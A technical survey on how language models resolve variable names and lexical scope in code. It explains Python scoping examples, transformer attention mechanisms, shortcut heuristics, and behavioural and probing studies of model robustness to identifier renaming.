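# How language models represent variable binding and lexical scope in code

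## What it means to resolve a name in code

In a computer program, the same name can stand for different variables in different places. Name resolution is the task of working out which definition a name refers to in each place the program reads it. A compiler or interpreter, the software that translates or runs a program, does this by following the programming language's fixed rules. A large language model has no such rules built in, and instead learns from a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next. It may learn to follow the programming language's rules, or it may rely on other cues. Experiments are needed to find out which, but they are awkward to design because the rules and the cues give the same answer in most ordinary code.

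An identifier is a name in source code, such as the name of a variable, parameter or function. A definition is a place that introduces a variable or gives it a value, and a use is a place that reads it. A variable binding is the link between a name and the variable or value it stands for. The lexical scope of a definition is the region of code in which that definition is visible. The nesting of the code determines this region, so one can in principle identify it from the text without running anything.

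### One program, two readings

The following six lines of Python are enough to separate the rules from the most obvious cue.

```python
rate = 3
def f(rate):
    return rate + 1
def g():
    return rate
print(f(10), g())
```

The program prints 11 and 3. Line 1 defines `rate` at the top level of the file. Line 2 introduces a second variable with the same name, the parameter of `f`, which exists only inside `f`. The use on line 3 refers to that parameter, which holds 10 during the call, so `f(10)` returns 11. The use on line 5 is inside `g`, which has no `rate` of its own, so it refers to the variable defined on line 1, and `g()` returns 3. Line 2 is an example of shadowing, in which an inner definition hides an outer one with the same name.

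A reader might instead match each use of the name to the nearest definition above it on the page. For the use on line 3, that is line 2, which is correct. For the use on line 5, it is also line 2, but that definition is the parameter of another function, and its only value in this program is 10. This reader would answer 11 and 10, which differs from the other reading's answer only in the second number.

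In the Python documentation's *Execution model*, a file, a function body and a class definition are each a block, and a name resolves to the nearest enclosing scope that defines it. "Nearest" refers to nesting, not distance on the page, so `f` does not count as enclosing `g` just because it is directly above it. *Defining Name Accessibility using Scope Graphs (Extended Edition)* (Zwaan and Bach Poulsen, 2024) represents each scope as a node, with an edge from an inner scope to the one that encloses it. Resolving a name means finding a matching definition in a scope reachable from the use. The program above has three nodes, for the file, `f` and `g`, and two edges, both leading to the file. No path runs from `g` to `f`, so the definition on line 2 is not a candidate for the use on line 5.

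Scoping rules differ between languages. In C-like languages a pair of curly braces opens a new scope, whereas in Python a `for` loop or an `if` statement does not. Zwaan and Bach Poulsen give a Java example in which the `private` keyword determines which field a name refers to. A class is nested inside one class and inherits from another, and both the outer class and the parent class have fields called `x` and `y`. The parent's `x` is private, so `x` in the nested class refers to the outer class's field. The parent's `y` is not private, so `y` refers to the parent's field.

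Python's own rules have also changed. *PEP 227* (Hylton, 2000), which introduced nested scopes, discusses a program with a global `x` set to 1 and a function that sets its own `x` to 2 and contains an inner function that prints `x`. Python 2.0 printed 1, and later versions print 2. Classes are an exception to nested scoping, because methods cannot read names from the class body by simple name even though they are written inside it. What a name refers to therefore depends on both the text and the set of rules in force, and a model trained on code in many languages has to apply the right set.

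### Why the spelling of a local name does not matter

Consistent renaming, or alpha-renaming, changes a variable's name at its definition and all its uses without changing the program's behaviour. The idea goes back to the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's minimal formal language of functions. Its first conversion rule lets one rename a local variable to any name not already in the term. Apinis and Ahman (2025), in *A Simple Formalization of Alpha-Equivalence*, sum up the intuition as "the names of local variables do not matter".

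Renaming `rate` to `amount` on lines 2 and 3 doesn't change the output, which is still 11 and 3. Renaming it only on line 2 makes the `rate` on line 3 refer to the `rate` on line 1, so `f(10)` returns 4. Church's condition about unused names prevents the opposite error, in which a reference to an outer variable becomes a reference to the parameter. For example, if `f` returned `rate + fee`, with `fee` defined at the top of the file, renaming the parameter to `fee` would turn the sum into `fee + fee`, and `f(10)` would return 20.

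In one example, Apinis and Ahman prove that two terms are equivalent. In Python, the terms would be written `lambda x: x(lambda x: y(x))` and `lambda a: a(lambda b: y(b))`, where `lambda` creates a function without a name. The first uses `x` for two different variables, the inner one shadowing the outer, while the second gives each variable its own name. To compare the terms, they walk down both at once, keeping a list of the enclosing parameters for each. Two local names match if they are at the same place in the two lists and no later entry hides either of them. This is useful for testing models because code with shadowing normally has an equivalent version without it, and a system that follows scope should treat the two alike.

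In real code, a call such as `f(rate=10)` names the parameter from outside the function, so it fails if `rate` is renamed only inside the function. To avoid such failures when they rename identifiers to test models, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, rename only identifiers defined in the code at hand and exclude cases in which a name affects dynamic lookup or outside code.

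### Which variable, and what it holds

Python has no declarations, and as a result text that comes after a use can change what the use refers to. Suppose someone adds one line to `g`:

```python
def g():
    return rate
    rate = 5
```

The new line never runs because the function has already returned, but `g()` now stops with an `UnboundLocalError`. According to the Python documentation, if a name is bound anywhere in a block, every use of that name in the block refers to the block's own variable. Assignment is a binding operation, so the `rate` in the `return` statement refers to a variable local to `g`, which has no value yet, and Python doesn't use the 3 at the top of the file. The Python documentation's *Programming FAQ* describes how programmers usually meet this error. A function that prints `x` works until someone adds `x += 1` at the end, and then the `print` fails. Hylton's proposal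 contains a more confusing example by Tim Peters, in which an inner function prints `i` and a `for` loop a page further down, in the enclosing function, determines which `i` that is.

In the broken `g` the name resolves without any difficulty and there is still no value to return. Name resolution and knowing the value are different tasks, then, and a loop shows the difference more plainly:

```python
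fs = []
for i in range(3):
    fs.append(lambda: i)
print([h() for h in fs])
```

This prints `[2, 2, 2]`. All three functions refer to the same `i`, and Python reads `i` when the program calls them, after the loop has left it at 2. Someone who expects 0, 1 and 2 has found the right variable but is wrong about when Python reads it. The FAQ recommends writing `lambda n=i: n`, which gives each function its own variable `n` and sets it when the function is defined, so the output is `[0, 1, 2]`.

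The rate program can show the same thing. If `rate = 7` is added between lines 5 and 6, `g()` returns 7, although line 5 still refers to the same top-level variable. The documentation describes a similar example as name resolution at run time, but here the program text already determines which variable `g` reads, and only its value is not determined until the call. Working out which assignment to that variable ran last is a matter of tracking values, not scope. A reader can also get the right values while resolving the name wrongly. If line 1 had set `rate` to 10, a reader who takes the nearest definition would also answer 11 and 10. A test of name resolution therefore needs different values at the competing definitions, because otherwise a correct output is not evidence that the name was resolved correctly.

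### How a transformer could do the job

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes a program's text without running it. The text is split into tokens, which may be whole identifiers such as `rate` or fragments of longer ones. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one vector per position through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which is enough to hold several facts at once, such as that the token on line 5 is the word `rate`, that it is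 a use, and that it is inside `g`.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. For position *i* with vector *x*ᵢ, a head computes a score against each available position *j*, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies over a weighted mixture of what it finds:

- score(*i*, *j*) = (W_Q *x*ᵢ) · (W_K *x*ⱼ)
- weights *A*ᵢⱼ = softmax of the scores over all *j* ≤ *i*
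- addition to the stream at *i* = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ W_O W_V *x*ⱼ

The four W's are matrices learned in training. Elhage and colleagues stress that where the head attends (the first two lines) is separable from what it copies from there (the third). Feed-forward layers between the attention layers process each position separately.

In the first layer, a head can use only the tokens and their positions. To a head at line 5, the three earlier occurrences of `rate`, including those on lines 1 and 2, therefore differ only in position. A head in a later layer can also use information added by earlier layers. Suppose that early layers mark each token with the function it belongs to, and mark the tokens on lines 1 and 2 as definitions. A later head at line 5 could then attend to a `rate` token that is a definition and belongs either to `g` or to the top level. Line 1 has such a token and line 2 does not.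 The head copies the 3, or some pointer to it, and a further head can carry it to the end of line 6, where the model has to produce the answer.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably* that this kind of design can work for code with real scopes. They use Mini-Husky, a small C-like language with curly-brace scopes and shadowing. Their construction first builds the program's syntax tree from the bottom up, then works down the tree and gives each item its scope as a short list of the blocks that enclose it. One more attention layer is then enough to match uses with definitions. For a program of *L* tokens whose syntax tree has depth below *D*, the number of layers and the width of the vectors grow only as O(log *L* + *D*), so a much longer file needs only slightly more of either if its code is not nested more deeply.

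This result shows what suitable weights could do, but not whether training finds them. The heads in the proof put all their attention on the best match, which trained heads only approximate. The team did train networks, but on type checking, and did not measure name resolution. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) gives one example of what training can find. A transformer trained on short synthetic programs learned to use its residual stream as a kind of addressable memory, though its task was to follow assignments from one variable to another.

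The proof also assumes a network that reads the whole program in both directions. In models that generate text, a position receives information only from itself and from earlier text, which is the *j* ≤ *i* condition above. This doesn't matter for the original line 5, because both candidate definitions come before it, but in the broken `g` the assignment `rate = 5` comes after `return rate`. The network's activations at the token `rate` in `return rate` are the same whether or not that assignment follows, so nothing computed there can reflect the correct resolution. A model can resolve the name correctly only at a later position. Similarly, the 10 in the rate program first appears on line 6, so at line 3 a model can at most represent that `rate` means the parameter, whatever its value will be.

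### Shortcuts that usually give the right answer

A model could handle ordinary code well without most of this machinery. The simplest shortcut is the one above, to take the nearest earlier definition with the same name. Another is to choose by position in the file, for example by always taking the first definition, since programmers often put constants at the top. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that could support both shortcuts in very small models without feed-forward layers. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were largely copying heads, which raise the probability of tokens that have already occurred, and a few heads in such models attended mainly by relative position.

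The ordinary meaning of a name is another kind of cue. If `g` were called `latest_rate`, a reader might well lean towards 10 because it is the more recent number, even though the function's name has no bearing on the scope of `rate`. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that the outputs of older models working on real code often drifted towards what misleading names suggested. As they point out, names carry information in code that people write, and relying on them is often sensible. It can cause errors when a name suggests something different from what the code's structure determines.

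Small changes to the rate program show how easily a shortcut hides. In each version below, the scope rules give the same output.

| Version of the program | Scope rules | Nearest earlier definition | First definition in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11, 3 | 11, 10 | 4, 3 |
| `g` placed before `f` | 11, 3 | 11, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Parameter of `f` renamed to `amount` | 11, 3 | 11, 3 | 11, 3 |
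| Line 1 moved below both functions | 11, 3 | 11, 10 | 11, 10 |

All three strategies give the same answer on the third version, which is what a careful programmer would write. Code that distinguishes them seems to be rare. Hylton's proposal describes a brief review of about 200,000 lines from three Python projects, which found only one case in which a nested function changed its behaviour because a global variable and an enclosing function's variable shared a name. That pattern is narrower than shadowing in general, but the result suggests that a high score on ordinary code is weak evidence about how a model handles scope.

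Experiments therefore use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in one small respect that changes either the correct answer or the answer a shortcut would give. The page *Binding* in Oliver's Notes describes the general pattern as a source, a use and a nearer distractor. It compares this with grammar, where the verb in "the key to the cabinets is rusty" has to agree with "key" and not with the closer "cabinets". It also separates two steps that can fail independently, marking the right source and delivering that mark to the place of use. A model might correctly represent line 1 as the top-level `rate` and still fetch line 2, because the head that fetches it selects by distance.

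### Three ways of looking inside

Outputs alone cannot show which of the two jobs went wrong. Researchers have three main instruments for this.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as which line defines the `rate` at the current token. If the probe succeeds on programs outside its training data, the activations contain enough information to work out the property, but the model may not use that information.

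An interchange intervention replaces an activation with the one from a different input to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. One could run the model on the rate program with 3 on line 1, run it again with 8, and copy the vector at line 5 from the second run into the first. If the model then answers 8 for `g()`, the vector carried the value itself and the model used it. If the vector had only pointed to line 1, the model would have answered 3, because line 1 still contains 3 in the first run.

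Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average, to see what the model can no longer do. If the model then gets `g()` wrong but still gets `f(10)` right, the head matters for `g()` but not for `f(10)`. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because another component may have compensated for the disabled one.

### The order of the checks

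It makes sense to test a model's behaviour first, because if the model answers 10 for `g()`, there is little to explain about how it follows scope. Behavioural tests can expose a shortcut, but passing them rules out only the shortcuts that would give a different answer from the scope rules on the test programs. Probes come next. They can show that the activations contain information about definitions or scopes, but not that the model relies on it.

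Interventions on a model's internal representations can show whether it relies on them to resolve a name. Researchers have used interventions to study how a model tags things that belong together (with what they call binding IDs), retrieves one of them later, and handles reassignments and chains of assignments. Much of this work uses lists of entities or straight-line assignments, in which no definition shadows another, so applying the findings to nested functions requires separate evidence. Studies of single attention heads that link a variable's use to its definition come closer to explaining how models resolve names in code, though a head that matters on one family of programs may be only part of what the model uses on others.

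The last topic is scope errors in code that models write, including attempts to detect these errors in coding agents, which edit and run programs on their own. The code is realistic and the mistakes have consequences, but a wrong variable in a finished program is not enough alone to determine whether the model got the scope, the value, or the programmer's intent wrong.

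## Testing whether a model follows scope or names

A behavioural test uses only a model's answers. When a minimal pair is designed so that the scope rules and a shortcut give different answers, wrong answers are as informative as right ones. If the wrong answers mostly match the shortcut's prediction, the model probably relies on the shortcut. If they are scattered, the model may just be bad at arithmetic or at following function calls.

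### Two minimal pairs

If the question is only what `g()` returns, the rate program from the previous section yields one pair, the original and a version in which the parameter of `f` is named `amount`. A reader who takes the nearest earlier definition gets only the original wrong.

The other pair uses the same six lines twice, once with `g` inside `f` and once with `g` after it:

```python
rate = 3
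def f(rate):
    def g():
        return rate
    return g()
print(f(10))
```

```python
rate = 3
def f(rate):
    return g()
def g():
    return rate
print(f(10))
```

The first program prints 10 because `g` is a closure, an inner function that can read the variables of the function around it. The second prints 3 because `g` is a top-level function there, and calling it from `f` makes no difference.

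| Program | Scope rules | Nearest earlier definition | First definition in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter has the name `amount` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parameter has the name `rate` | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| `g` inside `f` | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| `g` after `f` | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The closure pair is a stricter test than the parameter pair because each shortcut gives the right answer for exactly one of the closure pair's two programs. The parameter pair cannot detect a model that always uses the first definition.

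Scoring needs a baseline because a model may pick a wrong number just because it appears in the program. Suppose a model is tested on a hundred programs of each kind in the parameter pair, with varied names and numbers, and wrongly gives the argument of `f` in 30 of the programs with a shared name and in 2 of the others. That argument appears in both kinds, so the 2 errors are the baseline and the shared name accounts for the other 28. It also helps to run every program to confirm the expected output, as most of the teams below did with their altered code.

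### Scoring consistency under renaming

Another kind of test changes only the names, which leaves the correct answer the same, and checks whether the model's answer also stays the same. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) measure this with alpha-covariance, a score that Işık and other colleagues introduced in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024). One produces a set P of renamed versions of a problem, collects the model's answers, and translates any names in them back to the originals. U is the set of distinct answers that remain.

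alpha-covariance = 1 − (|U| − 1) / (|P| − 1)

A score of 1 means that renaming never changed the answer, and 0 means that every version produced a different one. Replacing `rate` everywhere in the original program with `fee`, then with `total`, then with `x` gives four versions, including the original. If a model predicts that `g()` returns 3, 3, 10 and 3, there are two distinct answers, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Answers of 3, 3, 10 and 10 would get the same score, because the formula counts distinct answers, not how often each occurs.

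The score can miss errors in scope. Işık and Li define a renaming as an exchange of names throughout the text, so the two variables called `rate` always change together. A model that takes the nearest earlier definition answers 10 in all four versions and gets a perfect score of 1, even though every answer is wrong. Detecting this error requires renaming the two variables separately, as in the parameter pair.

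A model can also give correct answers that are inconsistent. Işık and Li gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, formulas of propositional logic and asked for truth values that make each formula true. It answered 99.73 percent correctly. On a smaller sample, its alpha-covariance was 42.97 percent for formulas with three symbols and only 1.03 percent for those with five. Five symbols can be arranged in 120 ways, and nearly every rearrangement led to a different answer. Since almost all its answers were correct, the model must mostly have been choosing among several valid solutions. In a task with only one right output, such as predicting what a program prints, a low alpha-covariance does mean that the model made errors.

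The same experiments show how a model can learn to depend on names from its training data. Işık and Li trained small transformers on formulas whose symbols they had renamed, without changing the logic, so that the symbols always first appeared in the answer in the same order. A standard transformer trained on this data solved only 41.57 percent of ordinary test problems, compared with 95.62 percent for one trained on the normal data. Their own design keeps a parallel copy of the computation for each symbol, with shared weights, so renaming only reorders the copies and cannot affect the result. It solved 98.03 percent after the same restricted training. They tested it with up to ten symbols and do not expect it to be practical in its current form for programs with hundreds of local variables. These are logic tasks without nested scopes, but the public code used to train large models has similar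 regularities, such as loop counters often being named `i` even though the language doesn't require it.

### Exchanging two built-in functions

The best-known early test broke one of the strongest of these regularities. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, so after the line `len, print = print, len`, `len(print(x))` prints the length of `x`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub repositories, each of which had a description and used at least two built-in functions. They put a line like this above each function and compared the probabilities that a model gave to two continuations: the original body, which was now wrong, and the same body with the two names swapped.

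Every model tested in this way preferred the wrong body every time, so size could only affect how strongly the models preferred it. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred it more strongly, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.94 between size and error on logarithmic scales. The CodeGen models, which were trained on code, showed almost no trend. The larger of OpenAI's Codex models preferred the wrong body less strongly, but there were only two sizes to compare.

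The team could not read probabilities from the chat models of the time, so they showed them both programs and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly in 10 to 18 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in less than 4 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the models clearly favored the program that used the names with their usual meanings.

This test involves real shadowing, but only the simplest kind. Python keeps built-in names in an outermost scope, and the first line creates top-level variables that hide them. A model could resolve every name correctly and still fail, for example by linking `len` to the right variable but losing track of which function that variable now holds, which is `print`. Comparing probabilities also favours familiar text, and some of the original function bodies may well have been in the training data. The results are best read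 as showing how strongly models up to early 2023 favoured familiar code. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment on current models.

### Asking what the code is for

Later studies mostly use consistent renaming, and their results depend a good deal on the task. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise classes from ClassEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and used GPT-4o to grade the summaries. GPT-4o's own score for whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 when the team replaced the names. In one example, its summary of the original code identified a Minesweeper game, but its summary of the renamed version described updates to a grid line by line. On solutions to programming contests, where names are typically one or two letters long, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

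The first result isn't clearly a failure, because the name of a class is often the best evidence of its purpose, and a human reader would struggle without it too. A stronger test uses names that suggest a specific wrong answer. Shen and colleagues replaced the identifiers in each piece of code with those from an unrelated piece, then asked the model to choose between a description of the real code and a description of the code the names came from.

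| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Names from other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

The three stronger models performed about as well with placeholders such as `var0` as before, so the rest of the code was enough for them to choose correctly. They got about a quarter or a fifth of the cases wrong only when the names suggested the other description, so misleading names hurt their accuracy more than uninformative ones did.

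Shen and colleagues also give an example closer to how a program uses its variables. They took a function named `mean_absolute_deviation` with a local variable `mean`, swapped the two names, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to finish the code. It returned the variable, which still held the mean, as though the new name described its contents. The variable was in scope, but the model's code treated it as the wrong quantity. This is only one case, and in code completion a function's name is also a reasonable guide to what the programmer wants.

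The effect largely disappeared when nearby code determined the answer. In a separate test with 317 variables, Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's type, such as a list or a string, when literals and operations in the surrounding code determined it. Renaming the variable, even to suggest another type, changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points and did not always lower it.

### Wrong names in reconstructed code

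In a case study, a more recent model also understood code well but used bad names. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn deliberately scrambled JavaScript back into readable code. The scrambled program stored the original names in a table of strings, and he had replaced some of them with wrong ones. In a physics simulation, for example, he named the force that pushes objects apart `attraction`.

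The wrong names appeared in the reconstructed code in all eight baseline runs on the simulation, and in all five on a second program that finds paths through a grid. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics, or warning it that the table might be adversarial, did not help. The wrong names remained in all 12 runs across four versions of the prompt. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs checked for this, the model put a correct description of the operation next to the wrong name. For example, a comment might describe a value as the strength of repulsion while the variable was named `attraction`.

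The wording of the task affected the names more than the warnings did. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and the other main wrong name in none. With the same request, the model corrected all the names in the pathfinding program. It had also corrected wrong names when the code it was given was already readable. He suggests that the model may treat reconstruction as a kind of translation and keep the source's words even where it can detect that they are wrong.

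The samples were small and came from only two programs, and the one person who scored the comments knew which names were wrong. Even so, the result is a useful warning against treating a bad name in a model's output as a sign that the model has misunderstood the code. It also provides little evidence about scope, because a variable called `attraction` throughout still links every use to the right definition.

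### Asking what the code prints

Predicting a program's output is a cleaner test, because consistent renaming doesn't change the output. Le, Pham and colleagues also ran this test, on 96 of the more complex programs in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems and solutions. They used four naming schemes: neutral placeholders, strings of characters that look almost alike, words from an unrelated field such as medicine, and misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

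| Model | Original | Neutral | Lookalike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Lookalike names hurt performance the most in all four models, whereas misleading names should have hurt most if the models had mainly followed the meaning of names. Lookalike names have no meaning to follow, so the models most likely had trouble telling variables apart, which is closer to the problem of linking a use to its definition. But on 37 complex programs from ClassEval, the most harmful type of name varied by model: lookalike names for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, neutral names for GPT-4o, and misleading names for Qwen3-Coder.

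Part of the drop seems to occur because the original names had helped some models recall answers. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that lead to different outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike names and twice with misleading ones. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. A score that depends on recall will fall after renaming even if the model reads the code as well as before.

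Misleading names can make smaller models considerably less accurate. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested models on 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked through in an earlier study. A seven-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason, got 63.8 percent right with the original names, 64.2 percent with uninformative names and 51.8 percent with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B got 45.0, 44.0 and 34.2 percent in the same three conditions. The students' average hardly changed, at about 40, 39 and 38 percent.

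### Why another study found models mostly robust

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They replaced all the identifiers in CRUXEval, a standard set of 800 short Python functions, with names drawn at random from popular Python projects, then asked 14 models to predict the output. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.24 to 98.37 percent, GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.20 to 93.88, and most of the smaller open models lost between one and five points. GPT-5.2 fell much further, from 99.24 to 75.75 percent. The average loss among the other models was 2.8 points.

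The choice of programs explains much of the disagreement with the studies above. Every function in CRUXEval is already named `f`, so renaming removes less information. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench with neutral names and without step-by-step reasoning. The models lost an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval, close to the figure from Spiess and colleagues, and 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where the original function names are descriptive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.7 points on CRUXEval and 16.8 on LiveCodeBench.

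GPT-5.2's large drop probably has little to do with names. Spiess and colleagues report three other changes that brought it to about the same level:

| What changed | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| Names | 75.75% |
| Structure of the code, with the same behaviour | 76.40% |
| Inputs, with the code unchanged | 79.61% |
| Only the prompt, with extra instructions about types and errors | 76.17% |

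The last row used the original programs, names and inputs. The model lost 23 points when only the instructions changed, so it was probably not working out all those answers from the code. Recall of a well-known benchmark would fit this pattern, but Spiess and colleagues did not establish the cause. Also, about 4 percent of the answers in the last row were wrong because the model predicted an error that does not occur.

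Model strength also affects how much accuracy is lost, but not in a consistent direction. In the LiveCodeBench results from Le, Pham and colleagues, the two models that started near 100 percent generally lost less than the other two. But in Lam and colleagues' test, stronger models often lost more from neutral names, perhaps because they had more correct answers to lose. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 3.1 8B fell 4.3 points from 34.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 fell 16.4 points from 67.8 percent.

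### What written reasoning changes

A model that has to answer immediately must find the right variable, work out its value and produce the output in a single pass through its layers. If it can write out steps, it can record each variable's value and look it up later. Lam and colleagues compared the two ways of answering on programs altered with a combination of neutral names, more complicated conditions and useless extra code. The models lost an average of 24.6 percent of their original score when they answered directly and 14.6 percent when they reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss for GPT-4o from 19.7 to 4.9 percent, but increased it from 22.3 to 27.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest scores on the unchanged programs. Size alone does not explain the increase, because the loss for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 7B fell from 35.4 to 21.8 percent.

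Models trained to reason at length before answering did better still. With the same three changes, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most 1.75 percentage points on either collection, from starting scores above 93 percent. This is the best evidence here that a capable model can follow variables with uninformative names. These models were less reliable when a comment in the code suggested a false answer. On LiveCodeBench, such comments lowered o3-mini's score by 28 points at its highest reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-R1's by less than one.

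Some of the differences that Spiess and colleagues found between models may also come from different amounts of reasoning. Their prompt told models to output only the answer, but they used each provider's default settings, which may allow different amounts of hidden reasoning.

However, a model can explain its prediction and be correct even though its reasoning is flawed. For *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had experts read the explanations that six models of up to eight billion parameters gave for their predictions. Of Llama 3.2's correct answers, 61 percent came from flawed reasoning, compared with 13 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder. In one example, Qwen2.5-Coder predicted the wrong output for a function, then corrected itself when told it was wrong. After the researchers renamed one variable from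 `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, the model still had the wrong answer after five rounds of such feedback.

Telling models to distrust names does not reliably work either. Shen and colleagues told models that the names might have been altered, and had them replace the names with neutral ones before summarising the code. This narrowed the gap between results with the original names and results with misleading ones, but did not close it. Similarly, the warnings to Claude Opus 4.6 did not remove the wrong names from its code. For output prediction, a short list of each variable's value at each step seems a better safeguard than a general warning, because it gives the model something to check.

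### Few of these tests involve competing definitions

Most of this evidence is about names rather than scope. Consistent renaming leaves every use linked to the same definition, so a drop in accuracy shows that names affect the answer, but not that the model chose the wrong definition. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the model follows scope either, because without shadowing, shortcuts such as matching names can also give the right answer.

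| Study | What it changes | Relation to scope |
|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Exchanges two built-in functions at the top of the file | Real shadowing, one level deep |
| Lam and colleagues, extra code | Adds top-level variables with the same names as local ones, among other things | Some shadowing, mixed with other changes |
| Lam and colleagues, neutral names | Replaces names with placeholders | Renaming only |
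| Le, Pham and colleagues | Neutral, lookalike, unrelated and misleading names | Renaming only |
| Shen and colleagues | Neutral names and names from other code | Renaming only |
| Le, Nguyen and Nguyen | Uninformative and misleading names | Renaming only, apart from separate changes to control flow |
| Spiess and colleagues | Names from other projects | Renaming only |
| Guzmán Lorenzo | Wrong names in a table inside scrambled code | No competing definitions |

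The extra code in Lam and colleagues' benchmark is closest to the minimal pairs at the start of this section. Some of it adds a top-level variable with the same name as a local one. The local variable hides the new one, so the output doesn't change, but a reader who always takes the first definition in the file would be misled. Inserting extra code lowered accuracy by 8.0 points on CRUXEval and 3.9 on LiveCodeBench. These averages also include branches that never run and functions that are never called, so we can't tell how much the hidden variables contributed.

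Renaming tests can also change shadowing by accident. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska illustrate their method with a function that keeps a running total in a variable called `sum`, which is also the name of a built-in Python function. Renaming the variable to a random string removes both the shadowing and the name's meaning, so if a model's answer changed, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

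Direct behavioural tests of shadowing appear to be rare, and none of the studies above isolates closures. Some LiveCodeBench programs contain nested functions, but an average over all the programs cannot show how a model handles them. The practical way to check a given model is to generate a few hundred programs like the minimal pairs above, run them to get the correct outputs, and test the model both with and without written reasoning. A model that succeeds might still make the same mistakes in long files or in code it writes itself.

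An earlier study, *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022), tested scope directly. The researchers find a variable's declaration in a piece of code and insert a line at a random later point that prints the variable. A probe then predicts whether the variable is still in scope there. For instance, a Java variable declared inside the braces of an `if` statement is not available after the closing brace, even if the brace comes only a few characters after the declaration. The test does not cover shadowing, because it does not set two variables with the same name against each other. It is also not a behavioural test, since the answer comes from a probe.

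## Reading variable information from a model's activations

To follow scope, a transformer needs some representation of which variables are visible at each point in a program, and researchers can use probes to look for it. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, ran the Java scope test described above on several small code models. For two of them, PLBART and CodeT5, linear probes were wrong in only 1.4 to 6.1 percent of cases, depending on the size of the model and the part of it they read. The programs were real Java functions with nested blocks, so this is direct evidence about scope, though its strength depends on how the test works.

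### How to set up a probing study

A probing study starts with a property that has a definite value at a given point in a program, such as whether `y` is in scope on line 9. Researchers can determine that value with a parser and the language's scope rules, so they can label thousands of programs without reading them. Troshin and Chirkova started with 10,000 Java functions, inserted print statements, and used the nesting of the code to label each statement.

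The researchers then run the model on each program and record the vector *h* at one token and one layer. The model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a probability for each possible label:

*p* = softmax(*W* *h* + *b*)

Training adjusts only *W*, which has one row per label, and *b*, which has one number per label. Such a probe can do very little computation, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already computed most of what the answer requires. Troshin and Chirkova averaged the vectors for the fragments of the name in the inserted statement and trained a separate probe for each layer. Probes on middle layers usually worked best for questions about scope and data flow.

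The training and test programs also have to be separate. Programmers copy code, and if near-identical functions appear in both sets, a probe can succeed by recognising the function. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) kept each group of identical or near-identical files within one set, but files from the same project could still appear in both.

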